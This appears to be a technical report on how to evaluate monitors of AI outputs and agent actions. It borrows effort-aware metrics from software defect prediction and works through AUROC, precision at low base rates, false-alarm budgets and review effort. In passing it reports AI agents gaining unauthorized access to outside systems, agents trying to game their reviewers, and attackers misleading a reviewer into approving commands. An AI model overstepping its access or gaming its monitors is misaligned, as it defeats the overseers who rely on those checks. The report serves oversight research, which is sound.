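# Evaluating AI Output Monitors by the Review Effort They Save

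## What are output monitors and defect predictors, and why compare them?

An output monitor is a learned system that gives each output of an AI system a risk score and flags outputs that score above a threshold. People then review the flagged outputs. Companies use monitors because their AI systems produce far more text, code and actions than their staff can read. In this report, a bad output is one that a competent reviewer with enough time would want stopped or corrected.

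Software engineers have had a similar problem for much longer. A large program has thousands of files, some of them contain faults, and nobody has time to examine them all. Defect prediction means estimating which files or code changes contain a fault, to direct testing and review. Researchers at first judged defect predictors by how well they separated faulty code from sound code, which is how most researchers judge monitors today. Later they began to use effort-aware metrics, which also count the reviewer's effort, and some predictors that had scored well now scored poorly.

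### What a monitor does with one output

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the date of a treaty, and a monitor guesses whether the answer is false. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors built for this task. Some use only text, asking the model the same question several more times and checking whether the new answers agree with the first. Others use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or its internal activations. Each detector produces one score, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be false. If the score is 0.83 and the threshold is 0.7, the monitor flags the answer, and a reviewer looks up the treaty to decide whether the date is wrong. *OpenHalDet* covers only the scoring step. It reports each detector's running time but has no review queue.

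A code change written by an AI agent usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of edits that someone approves before it joins the main code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which they class as an output monitor. It reads the edits and the surrounding code, can run the program, and leaves a comment where it finds a likely fault. The comment is the flag, and the author of the pull request makes the decision. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's Codex agent had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. (An author may ignore a correct comment, so 46% is only a rough guide to how often the comments are right.)

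Where should the threshold sit? Trębacz and colleagues want findings that maximize

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where each C is a cost: what a true finding saves, what a person spends checking it, and the extra damage from a false alarm. A finding is worth showing only if the total is positive. Rearranged, that means

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

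The right threshold for commenting depends on human time as well as on the quality of the score. Suppose checking a comment takes 6 minutes and a false alarm disrupts concentration for another 4. If a missed bug would waste two hours, the reviewer should comment whenever its estimated probability of a bug is above about 8%. If the bug would waste only 20 minutes, the threshold rises to about 42%.

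The third case is a long record of an agent's actions, such as running commands, opening files and contacting websites. A monitor can judge these one at a time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by coding agents. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user to ask for permission. A second AI agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. The coding agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

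The monitor can instead judge the whole record. In one test, Trębacz and colleagues count a record as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. A person who receives such a flag may have a lot to read, so developers tend to add more filters between the monitor and that person. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a second-stage filter at Anthropic removes false positives and passes about 50 agent records a week to researchers for manual review.

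### The same steps in defect prediction

The older form of defect prediction works on files. *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021) describes the usual procedure. Researchers take an early version of a program and label each file buggy or clean, based on the defects found in a set period after release, such as six months. They train a classifier on these labels and measurable features of each file, then use it to predict which files in a later version are buggy. The purpose, according to *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020), is to help practitioners spend limited quality-assurance resources on the riskiest code.

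A flagged file can still be thousands of lines long. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, add that it may be unclear who should look at it, since up to 155 developers had touched some files in the Mozilla project. They also note that the warning comes late, when the author has forgotten the details. They therefore predicted defects in single code changes as developers submit them, which they called "just-in-time" prediction. Mockus and Weiss had worked at this level in 2000 for a telecommunications system, but Kamei and colleagues covered eleven projects and more than 250,000 changes.

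The defect predictor uses up to 14 facts about a change, such as how many files it touches, how many lines it adds, whether it fixes an earlier defect, and how experienced its author is. A logistic regression uses these to estimate the probability that the change introduces a defect. If the probability is above 0.5, the predictor flags the change and a developer inspects it. An output monitor follows the same procedure but uses a different kind of evidence.

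The labels come from later repairs. For most of the projects, an algorithm called SZZ finds a change that fixed a defect, confirms it against the bug tracker, and traces the lines that the fix altered back to the earlier change that last touched them. It labels that earlier change "defect-inducing". A change whose defect nobody has fixed yet is therefore labeled clean.

### Four outcomes and five measures

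A flag, or its absence, can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. Kamei and colleagues work through an average day in their open-source projects, with 9.4 changes, of which 1.9 are defective. This table adds the cells they leave out.

| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positives (TP): 1.3 | false positives (FP): 2.1 |
| Not flagged | false negatives (FN): 0.6 | true negatives (TN): 5.4 |

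Five measures recur throughout the literature on both subjects. The percentages are for the same average day.

- Recall is the share of bad items that the system flags: TP / (TP + FN), here 67%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad: TP / (TP + FP), here 37%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good items that the system flags: FP / (FP + TN), here 28%.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are bad: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), here 20%.
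- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random bad item scores higher than a random good one: P(score of bad > score of good), with ties counting half.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 when every bad item scores higher than every good one. Recall, precision and the false-positive rate all depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more bad items but also flags more good ones. None of the five metrics measures the time people spend on review.

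Kamei and colleagues thought their results were good enough for practice because developers would needlessly check only 2.1 changes a day. That argument depends on the volume of changes as much as on the predictor. At a thousand times the volume, the same percentages would mean 2,100 needless checks a day.

In an invented example, an organisation's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a week, of which 50 are bad, so the base rate is 0.5%. Review takes 6 minutes on average, though some outputs take far longer than others. Reviewing everything takes 1,000 hours. That is a full working week for 25 people, or 20 hours of review for each bad output found. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks the bad output higher in about 448,000 of the 497,500 (50 × 9,950) possible pairs of one bad and one good output.

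### Why review is the scarce resource

Producing code now takes much less effort than it used to, but the effort of reading it has not fallen as much. According to *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), the code-hosting site GitHub recorded one billion commits (saved code changes) in all of 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026.

The best evidence on how this affects reviewers comes from a single mid-sized software firm. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer handled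 about twice as many requests. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the number of requests understates the extra reading.

The firm kept up by having people review a smaller share of its pull requests. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved silently held at around half. If the 89% and the volume figure start from the same months, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review at the end as at the beginning.

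Merge rates and reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) stayed roughly flat, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn, however, that such short-term measures miss defects and incidents. The firm was also unusual in having no cap on spending for AI tools, so others may see less growth in volume. But even smaller growth would cause a shortfall at an organisation that had just enough reviewer time to check all its outputs. If the organisation in the example started from that point and grew as this firm did, it would need 3,100 hours of review a week and have 1,500.

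### Where the comparison holds, and where it may fail

Monitors and defect predictors both look for a minority of faulty items when there are too few reviewers to check everything. Some researchers have already applied defect-prediction methods to AI output. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents, using facts available when the agent opens the request, such as its size and file types. They predicted which requests would draw the most reviews and comments, not which contained bad code. Dangerous requests aren't always the ones that take the most effort to review, so a monitor meant to save effort needs to estimate both danger and effort.

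Both fields also have to deal with late labels. *KG-Commit* (2026) describes just-in-time prediction as a setting where changes arrive as a stream and their labels follow later. Something similar happened when Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents, which it disclosed on July 30, 2026. It later found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. For at least half a year, anyone using the record of that incident to train or test a monitor would have labeled it good.

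Bad outputs can be much rarer than defective code changes, which weakens the comparison. *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (Huang, Xia and Lo, 2018) lists defect rates from 5% of changes (Mozilla) to 36% (Bugzilla) in a dataset that Kamei and colleagues published and later researchers reused. The invented organisation's 0.5% is a tenth of the lowest figure, and three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is far below that. Lower base rates reduce precision and make testing more work. A tester who labels 1,000 random Mozilla changes finds about 50 defective ones, whereas reviewing 1,000 random outputs in the example takes 100 hours and finds about five bad ones. OpenAI had this problem when testing Auto-review. Its ordinary internal traffic held too few dangerous actions to measure recall, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones,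 and the reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of those that represented an overeager agent. That figure may not hold for real cases if they differ from the synthetic ones.

The volume of transcripts makes it even harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At 6 minutes each, people would need 920,000 hours to read the flagged ones. Anthropic used its own models for much of the work.

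The monitored system also changes faster than a software team. Researchers have documented that defect predictors go stale, but a project's developers and habits mostly change gradually, whereas an AI company can replace the model that writes all the output in a single release. During the study by He and colleagues, Anthropic released three frontier models in about five months: Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If labels took six months, as in file-level defect prediction, each model's labels would be complete only after its successor had arrived.

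Finally, programmers rarely try to get their bugs past a defect predictor, but some users of AI systems do try to avoid detection, and the AI system itself may too. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated attackers working on OpenAI's behalf misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped. The company also watches for attempts by the coding agent to game its reviewer. An opponent who learns what gets through will send more of it, so recall measured on last month's ordinary traffic may be a poor estimate of recall on next month's attacks. Defect prediction offers hardly any experience with this problem, and a monitor meant to stop deliberate evasion needs tests in which someone tries to beat it.

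## What does a monitor's accuracy score say when bad outputs are rare?

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks pairs of outputs, regardless of the flagging threshold or the base rate of bad outputs. Reviewers work through a list of flagged outputs, and the share that are bad depends heavily on both.

### From recall to precision

Suppose an AI system produces N outputs, of which a share π are bad. A monitor with recall R flags πRN bad outputs. If its false-positive rate is F, it also flags (1 − π)FN good ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

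precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, calls this "Precision@π" because the tester sets π, the share of bad cases, to a realistic value instead of using the test set's share.

The invented organisation has 50 bad and 9,950 good outputs a week, so π, the share of outputs that are bad, is 0.005. Suppose it can set its monitor to either of two thresholds.

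| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Bad outputs flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Good outputs flagged | 498 | 100 |
| All flags | 543 | 135 |
| Precision | 8% | 26% |
| Review at 6 minutes each | 54 hours | 13 hours |

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but here it makes 11 out of 12 flags false alarms, because there are 199 good outputs for every bad one. The lower threshold catches ten more bad outputs and costs about 41 more hours, or roughly four hours for each extra one. At the higher threshold, each bad output costs 23 minutes. (These hours assume that flagged outputs take the average time to review, which may be wrong.)

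The formula is easier to use as odds. Among the flags, the ratio of bad outputs to good ones is

(R / F) × π / (1 − π).

The first factor describes the monitor at one threshold, and the second describes the traffic. At the lower threshold R/F is 18, so the flags include 18 bad outputs for every 199 good ones. At the higher threshold R/F is 70, so they include 70 bad outputs for every 199 good ones. For half the flags to be correct, R/F would have to reach 199. At 70% recall, that would require a false-positive rate of 0.35%.

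Real monitors are often far from that. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for false entries in reference lists. If 2% of entries are false, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini caught fewer false entries but raised far fewer false alarms. These precisions correspond to an R/F of about 2 for GPT-5.1 and 5 for Gemini. At the invented organisation's base rate, the same ratios would give precisions of 1% and 2.5%.

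*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of records contained attacks. If only 0.1% of records did, its precision would be 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for every true one.

Precision also depends on which good records are in the test. The 12.2 figure comes from a mixture in which 27% of the good records were "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% base rate, precision was 11.7% with only ordinary good records, 7.6% with the mixture, and 3.9% with only hard negatives. A tester can therefore triple a monitor's precision by choosing easier good records, so a precision figure means little unless the tester describes the good records used.

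### What AUROC averages

Each threshold gives one false-positive rate and one recall. The ROC curve plots recall against false-positive rate for every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. AUROC is therefore the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally.

Most of those rates are too high to be useful to a reviewer. A false-positive rate of 50% would give the invented organisation 4,975 false alarms a week, which would take nearly 500 hours to review. If it has 100 hours, it can review 1,000 outputs, so its false-positive rate can't go much above 10%. The other 90% of the rates in the average come from thresholds that would flag more outputs than it can review.

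Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore require very different amounts of review. Suppose monitor A scores 40 of the 50 bad outputs above every good output and scores the other ten at random. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Monitor B spreads all 50 bad outputs evenly among the top-scoring fifth of the good ones. Each bad output scores above the lower 80% of good outputs and, on average, half of the rest, so the AUROC is again 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

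| False-positive rate | False alarms a week | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 80% | 5% |
| 5% | 498 | 81% | 25% |
| 20% | 1,990 | 84% | 100% |

With time for 135 reviews, the organisation would find 40 bad outputs using A and three using B. B is the better choice only if the organisation can review more than about 1,700 outputs a week.

A very high AUROC does guarantee something. Recall never falls as the false-positive rate rises, so if recall is R at a false-positive rate of F, the area under the curve can be at most RF + (1 − F). Rearranged, this gives

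R ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / F.

An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees at least 80% recall at a false-positive rate of 5%, but does not guarantee any recall at a rate of 1%. An AUROC of 0.9 does not guarantee any recall at false-positive rates up to 10%. A buyer who knows only the AUROC would need it to be at least 0.998 to be sure of 80% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Actual monitors usually do better than this worst case, though not always well enough. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a monitor that used an agent's internal activations as well as its visible behavior. The researchers set a target in advance of catching at least 80% of bad cases at false positive limits of 5% and 10%. On one data set, the monitor's AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64% of bad cases at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit. On another, its AUROC was lower, at 0.935, but it caught more bad cases,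 72% and 78%.

AUROC ranked the wrong predictor first in a study of software defects. *Software Defect Prediction evaluation* (Lavazza, Morasca and Rotoloni, 2025) compares two simple predictors on a version of the Ivy software in which 11.4% of modules were faulty. The predictor based on the complexity of a module's methods had an AUROC of 0.738, and the one based on the module's dependence on other modules had 0.668. The paper then considers only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 11.4% and a recall above it, because flagging 11.4% of modules at random would give a value of 11.4% for both. In that region the order reversed. The dependence predictor's ROC curve had 20.5% of the region beneath it, and the complexity predictor's had 7.3%.

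Their boundary works poorly for rarer faults. At a base rate of 0.5%, it would exclude every threshold with a false-positive rate above 0.5%, including the one that lets the invented organisation find 35 of its 50 bad outputs in 13 hours. An organisation should instead base the boundary on the number of outputs it can review.

### The case for AUROC, and the reply

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses AUROC to compare detectors across languages for two good reasons. AUROC needs no threshold, and plain accuracy misleads when one class is much larger than the other. In the invented organisation, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate, but its AUROC of 0.5 correctly shows that it is worthless.

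*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which studies detectors of mistaken tool calls, adds that AUROC does not depend on the share of calls that are mistaken. Some AI models make many more mistakes than others, so a measure that changed with the error rate would mix up the quality of the detector with the quality of the model. AUROC avoids this as long as neither the good cases nor the bad cases become easier or harder to recognize when the error rate changes.

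However, the base rate doesn't affect recall at a fixed false-positive rate either, because recall is computed only from the bad cases and the false-positive rate only from the good ones. This measure also describes a threshold that somebody might use. Avoiding the choice of a threshold helps a researcher who wants to know whether a score contains any signal at all, but an organisation has to choose one eventually, or at least decide where reviewers will stop.

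AUROC can also mislead because it doesn't depend on the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), about tools that predict violence, gives approximate figures for a tool with an AUROC of 0.70. The tool's precision is about 70% if half the people it assesses become violent, 25% if a tenth do, and 10% if 3% do. The AUROC is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show that most of the flags are false in the last two.

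*PSA*, a forum post addressed to alignment researchers, proposes a standard that would fix much of this. Researchers would report recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plot the ROC curve on logarithmic scales, which make the region of very low rates visible. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks, where an attack that reveals a secret about one person in 1,000 with certainty is serious but can have the same AUROC as one that does slightly better than chance on everybody, which is not. The post was a response to Anthropic's work on detecting "sleeper agents" (models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears), where the AUROCs were all between about 97% and 99%, so it was hard to tell from them which detector was best. A reply to the post redrew Anthropic's main plot on logarithmic scales and added recall at the three rates. In the invented organisation, those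 rates correspond to about 10, 100 and 498 false alarms a week, which is a useful range of budgets.

Another option is the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. At a base rate of 0.5%, it is about 0.80 for monitor A above and 0.02 for monitor B, so it separates them clearly. But it depends on the base rate, and random scoring gets an area equal to the base rate instead of 0.5. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* therefore divides the area by the base rate before comparing models.

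### Why scores from balanced benchmarks do not carry over

Benchmark designers often make half their cases bad, because a realistic share would leave them with too few bad cases to study. This leaves recall and the false-positive rate alone but greatly inflates precision. It also inflates F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The order in which F1 ranks two options can reverse when bad outputs become rarer. On a balanced benchmark, the lower threshold from the first table has an F1 of 0.92 and the higher one 0.82. In the organisation's real traffic, the lower threshold has an F1 of 0.15 and the higher one 0.38. A team that used F1 on the benchmark to choose its threshold would pick the one with four times as many flags. Precision also falls as bad outputs become rarer, but *HALLMARK* points out that the ranking of tools by precision stays the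 same at any base rate, because the ratio R/F determines it.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a balanced benchmark that avoids this problem. It contains 3,010 samples of question answering, coding and reasoning, with one bad response and one good response for each request. The bad responses include safety violations, cases where a hint sways the model towards a wrong answer, and cases where the model exploits a loophole in the task. Yang and colleagues asked 22 language models for a yes-or-no verdict on each sample. They report the miss rate (1 minus recall) and the false-alarm rate (the false-positive rate).

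A reader who has both rates can recalculate precision for other traffic. The last two columns of this table show that calculation for four of the models, using the invented organisation's 10,000 outputs.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision on the benchmark | Precision at 0.5% bad | Flags a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 70% | 1.2% | 3,625 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 67% | 1.0% | 4,121 |
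| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 32% | 67% | 1.0% | 3,216 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 64% | 0.9% | 3,916 |

A random output has a 0.5% chance of being bad, and a flag from one of these monitors only about doubles that chance. This estimate may be too pessimistic. The benchmark's good samples answer the same requests as its bad ones, and many of those requests contain a temptation to misbehave, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues also concentrated on inexpensive models, which are well behind the best available in late 2026. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.2%, a thirtieth of its benchmark rate, to reach 26% precision with the same recall.

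Across the 22 models, those that missed fewer bad outputs tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54). Changing the instructions led to a similar trade-off. When Yang and colleagues told Gemini to quote evidence, its miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. In the invented organisation, that would mean catching four more bad outputs and raising about 2,200 more false alarms.

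### A fixed false-positive rate or a fixed number of flags?

A tester can account for review capacity by limiting either the share of good outputs that the monitor flags or the total number of flags. In live traffic with few bad outputs, the two limits are nearly equivalent, because almost every flag is a false alarm.

On a balanced benchmark, fixing the share of outputs a monitor can flag is very different from fixing its false-positive rate. A monitor limited to flagging 2% of the samples in AutoMonitor-Bench can flag 60, but 1,505 are bad, so even a perfect monitor would have a recall of 4%. In the invented organisation, 2% of outputs is 200, enough to include all 50 bad ones. A fixed false-positive rate is therefore the better choice for a benchmark with an artificial base rate.

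A limit on the number of flags fits how a review team works better than a limit on the false-positive rate. Managers know how many flags their staff can handle, but they can't measure the false-positive rate without reviewing outputs that the monitor didn't flag. The two limits also give different results when bad outputs become more common. Suppose a faulty update raises the number of bad outputs from 50 to 500 in one week. The higher threshold, with 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would now raise 445 flags, of which 350 would be correct. A team that stopped at 135 flags could find at most 27% of the bad outputs. Testers should report recall under both limits and include a week with a similar surge in bad outputs.

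### A benchmark that sets a limit on false alarms

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors of AI agents at a fixed false-positive rate. The benchmark, from October 2026, has about 6,200 records of agents at work. In some, a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of innocent-looking requests, and in others, the agent reads material that contains the harmful instruction. The paper tests 17 monitor configurations, which score messages as each record unfolds. A monitor flags a record the first time a score reaches the threshold.

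They rejected F1 because it depends on the base rate, and instead reported recall with the false-positive rate held to 10%. They also measured timing, crediting a flag only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the action that completed the harm. These results are for four of the configurations, all using Gemma 4.

| What the monitor rates | Split requests: AUROC | Recall | In time | Hidden instructions: AUROC | Recall | In time |
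|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | – | – |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations that another step picks out | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

On split requests, the monitor with the highest AUROC and recall had the worst timing. Most of the flags that received no credit came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparatory steps, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. A reviewer might well want to see suspicious preparation, so the timing score understates how useful these monitors are. The timing score matters most when a flag automatically stops the agent, because stopping too early can interrupt legitimate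 work.

The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold using the same good records on which they measured false alarms. When they chose it on separate records instead, recall barely changed, but timing credit on split requests fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

A 10% limit on the false alarm rate would allow 995 false alarms a week in the invented organisation, which would take about 100 hours to review. With 94% recall, the monitor would also raise 47 true flags, giving a precision of 4.5%. The false alarm rate would also exceed the limit on some kinds of good record. In one test, the agent refused to continue at the first harmful step, so nothing bad happened, but most of the monitors that rate the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of those records.

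Much stricter limits on false alarms would be hard to test on this data. For split requests, Pramod and colleagues measured false alarms on 525 good records, so a 1% rate is about five records and a 0.1% rate is about half a record.

### Monitors with too many tied scores

The dashes in the table mark a monitor that could not meet the 10% limit at any threshold. It gave so many good records the highest possible score that even the strictest threshold flagged 63% of them. The good records in this part of the benchmark also contain a hidden instruction, which the agent ignores, so a monitor that rates the content of the conversation reacts to both good and bad records. In general, if a share φ of good outputs has the top score, the false-positive rate is either zero, when the monitor flags nothing, or at least φ.

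Monitors more often lack a usable threshold as the false-alarm budget shrinks. Pramod and colleagues ran three core monitors on Gemma 4 against both kinds of misuse, for six combinations. With a false-alarm limit of 2%, or 199 a week in the invented organisation, five of the six had no usable threshold.

Coarse scores can limit recall even when the top score produces no false positives. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message a whole number from 1 to 10. On split requests, a threshold of 9 produced a false-positive rate of about 14%, which was over the limit, and a threshold of 10 produced no false positives. The monitor therefore had to use 10, where its recall was only 55%, although its AUROC was about 0.945.

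A yes-or-no verdict is the extreme case, since all flagged outputs tie. A team could review a random sample of them, but that loses most of the monitor's benefit. If the invented organisation used Gemini 2.5 Flash as in AutoMonitor-Bench and had time to review 135 of the 3,625 flagged outputs, it would expect to find one or two bad ones.

Finer scores are a better remedy. Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers from each model they ran themselves, which gives steps of 0.2 instead of 1. For the safety classifiers Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, they used the probability each classifier assigned to "unsafe", and few good records in the split-request test then scored near the top. They also suggest reporting the number of distinct scores beside the AUROC. In one configuration, where a model used up its word limit on reasoning before it gave a score, the number of distinct scores dropped from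 303 to 10 and the AUROC from 0.967 to 0.500.

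## How does defect prediction score a ranking by effort?

Recall, precision and AUROC don't account for how long each item takes to check. A file of 3,000 lines takes far longer to read than a file of 30, and it is also more likely to contain a fault. A defect predictor can therefore score well by ranking large files first, which may save the reviewer no time.

In *Evaluation von Modellen zur Fehlervorhersage*, a summary of their studies from 2009 and 2010, Mende and Koschke ranked the files in 15 public data sets by size alone, largest first. The top 20% of files contained 60% of the faults on average, so the ranking did not do much worse than many published predictors. However, those files also contained 64% of the code. A reviewer who followed the same ranking but had time for 20% of the lines, instead of 20% of the files, would have found 17% of the faults, compared with 20% for picking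 files at random. In one NASA data set, the largest fifth of the files contained 95% of the faults, but a reviewer with time for a fifth of the lines would have found only 6%.

More serious predictors had the same problem. Mende and Koschke concluded that many common ones were barely worth using if effort depends on file length. Lavazza, Rotoloni and Morasca (2025), in *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics*, credit them with a stronger finding, that some predictors with reasonable ordinary scores do worse than random order. D'Ambros, Lanza and Robbes (2012), in *Evaluating defect prediction approaches*, describe the new aim that came out of this work: choose files so that reviewers find as many bugs as possible for the effort they spend. (Nearly all of this research uses lines of code to stand for effort, which is only a rough guide to reviewing time.)

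### The cost-effectiveness curve

Arisholm, Briand and Johannessen (2010), in *A systematic and comprehensive investigation of methods to build and evaluate fault prediction models*, used a curve that shows what a reviewer gets for each amount of effort. To draw it, put the items in ranked order. Let eᵢ be the effort of reviewing item i, and let bᵢ be 1 if the item is bad and 0 if it is good. After k reviews, the curve passes through the point

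x = (e₁ + … + eₖ) / total effort, y = (b₁ + … + bₖ) / total number of bad items.

The x-axis is the share of effort spent, and the y-axis is the recall so far. A diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) shows the average result of a random order, and a useful ranking stays above it.

Here is a small example with five outputs, which take 100 minutes to review in total. The estimated risks are invented.

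| Output | Review time | Bad? | Estimated risk | Risk per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | Yes | 90% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 10 minutes | Yes | 60% | 6% |
| 3 | 5 minutes | No | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 20 minutes | No | 40% | 2% |
| 5 | 5 minutes | Yes | 50% | 10% |

Ranking by risk gives the order 1, 2, 5, 4, 3. Ranking by risk per minute gives 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. The two curves go through these points:

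| Minutes spent | Bad outputs found, by risk | Bad outputs found, by risk per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 |
| 70 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |

A reviewer with 20 minutes who follows the ranking by risk finishes no reviews. With the ranking by risk per minute, the same reviewer finishes three reviews and finds two of the three bad outputs. Yet the ranking by risk is perfect by the usual standard, with an AUROC of 1, because every bad output has a higher estimated risk than every good one. Dividing risk by minutes lowers the AUROC to 0.67, because output 1 falls below both good outputs.

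The curves also cross, so which ranking is better depends on the budget. With 75 minutes, a reviewer finds all three bad outputs using the ranking by risk and still finds two using the other ranking.

### What if the next output does not fit?

The result for 20 minutes depends on the stopping rule. Under the usual rule, given by Lavazza and colleagues, reviewers follow the ranking, review only whole items, and stop when the next item would exceed the remaining budget, leaving any spare minutes unused.

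Another rule would let the reviewer skip output 1 and take the next outputs that fit the budget. The reviewer would then get through outputs 2, 5 and 3 in exactly 20 minutes and find two bad ones. A tester could also give partial credit, so that 20 minutes of a 60-minute review counts as a third of a bad output. For the same ranking and budget, recall is 0% under the stopping rule, 67% with skipping and 11% with partial credit.

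Stopping at the first output too long for the remaining budget is a sensible default for comparing monitors, because skipping such outputs hides the flaw in a ranking that puts them first. But if a team's reviewers do skip long outputs, the tester should score the monitor that way. The choice matters a lot when a reviewer has an hour and some outputs take all of it, but hardly at all when each output takes a tiny part of the budget.

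### Recall at 20% effort, PofB, NPofB and Popt

Recall at 20% effort is the height of the curve when reviewers have spent a fifth of the effort needed to review everything. In the example, it is 0% for the ranking by risk and 67% for the ranking by risk per minute. A random order would average 22% under the stopping rule.

PofB20 is the percentage of bugs that a developer finds by reading the first 20% of the code, in descending order of estimated defect probability. It equals recall at 20% effort if no file contains more than one bug (Guo, Shepperd and Li, 2024, *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors*). The same measure exists for other budgets, such as PofB10 and PofB50. NPofB, the normalised version, ranks items by their defect probability divided by their size.

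Çarka, Esposito and Falessi (2022), in *On effort-aware metrics for defect prediction*, illustrate the difference with seven pieces of code totalling 1,790 lines, three of them defective. The budget is 358 lines. Ranked by probability, the first two take 220 lines and the third would take another 250, so the developer stops after finding one defect, and PofB20 is 33%. Ranked by probability per line, the first three take 300 lines and include two defects, so NPofB20 is 67%. (Skipping the item that doesn't fit would have given 67% for both rankings.)

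Popt summarizes the whole curve. If S is the area under it,

Popt = 1 − (S_best − S) / (S_best − S_worst).

The best order takes the bad items first, from shortest to longest, and then the good ones. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) defines the worst order as the reverse, with items sorted from lowest to highest actual defect density. Popt is therefore 1 for the best order, 0 for the worst and 0.5 for random order. Some papers leave out the division and report 1 − (S_best − S), which gives different numbers under the same name.

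In the example, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.808 for the best order (5, 2, 1, 3, 4) and 0.192 for the worst. The ranking by risk has an area of 0.442, so its Popt is

1 − (0.808 − 0.442) / (0.808 − 0.192) = 0.41.

This is worse than random order, despite the perfect AUROC. The ranking by risk per minute has an area of 0.725 and a Popt of 0.86.

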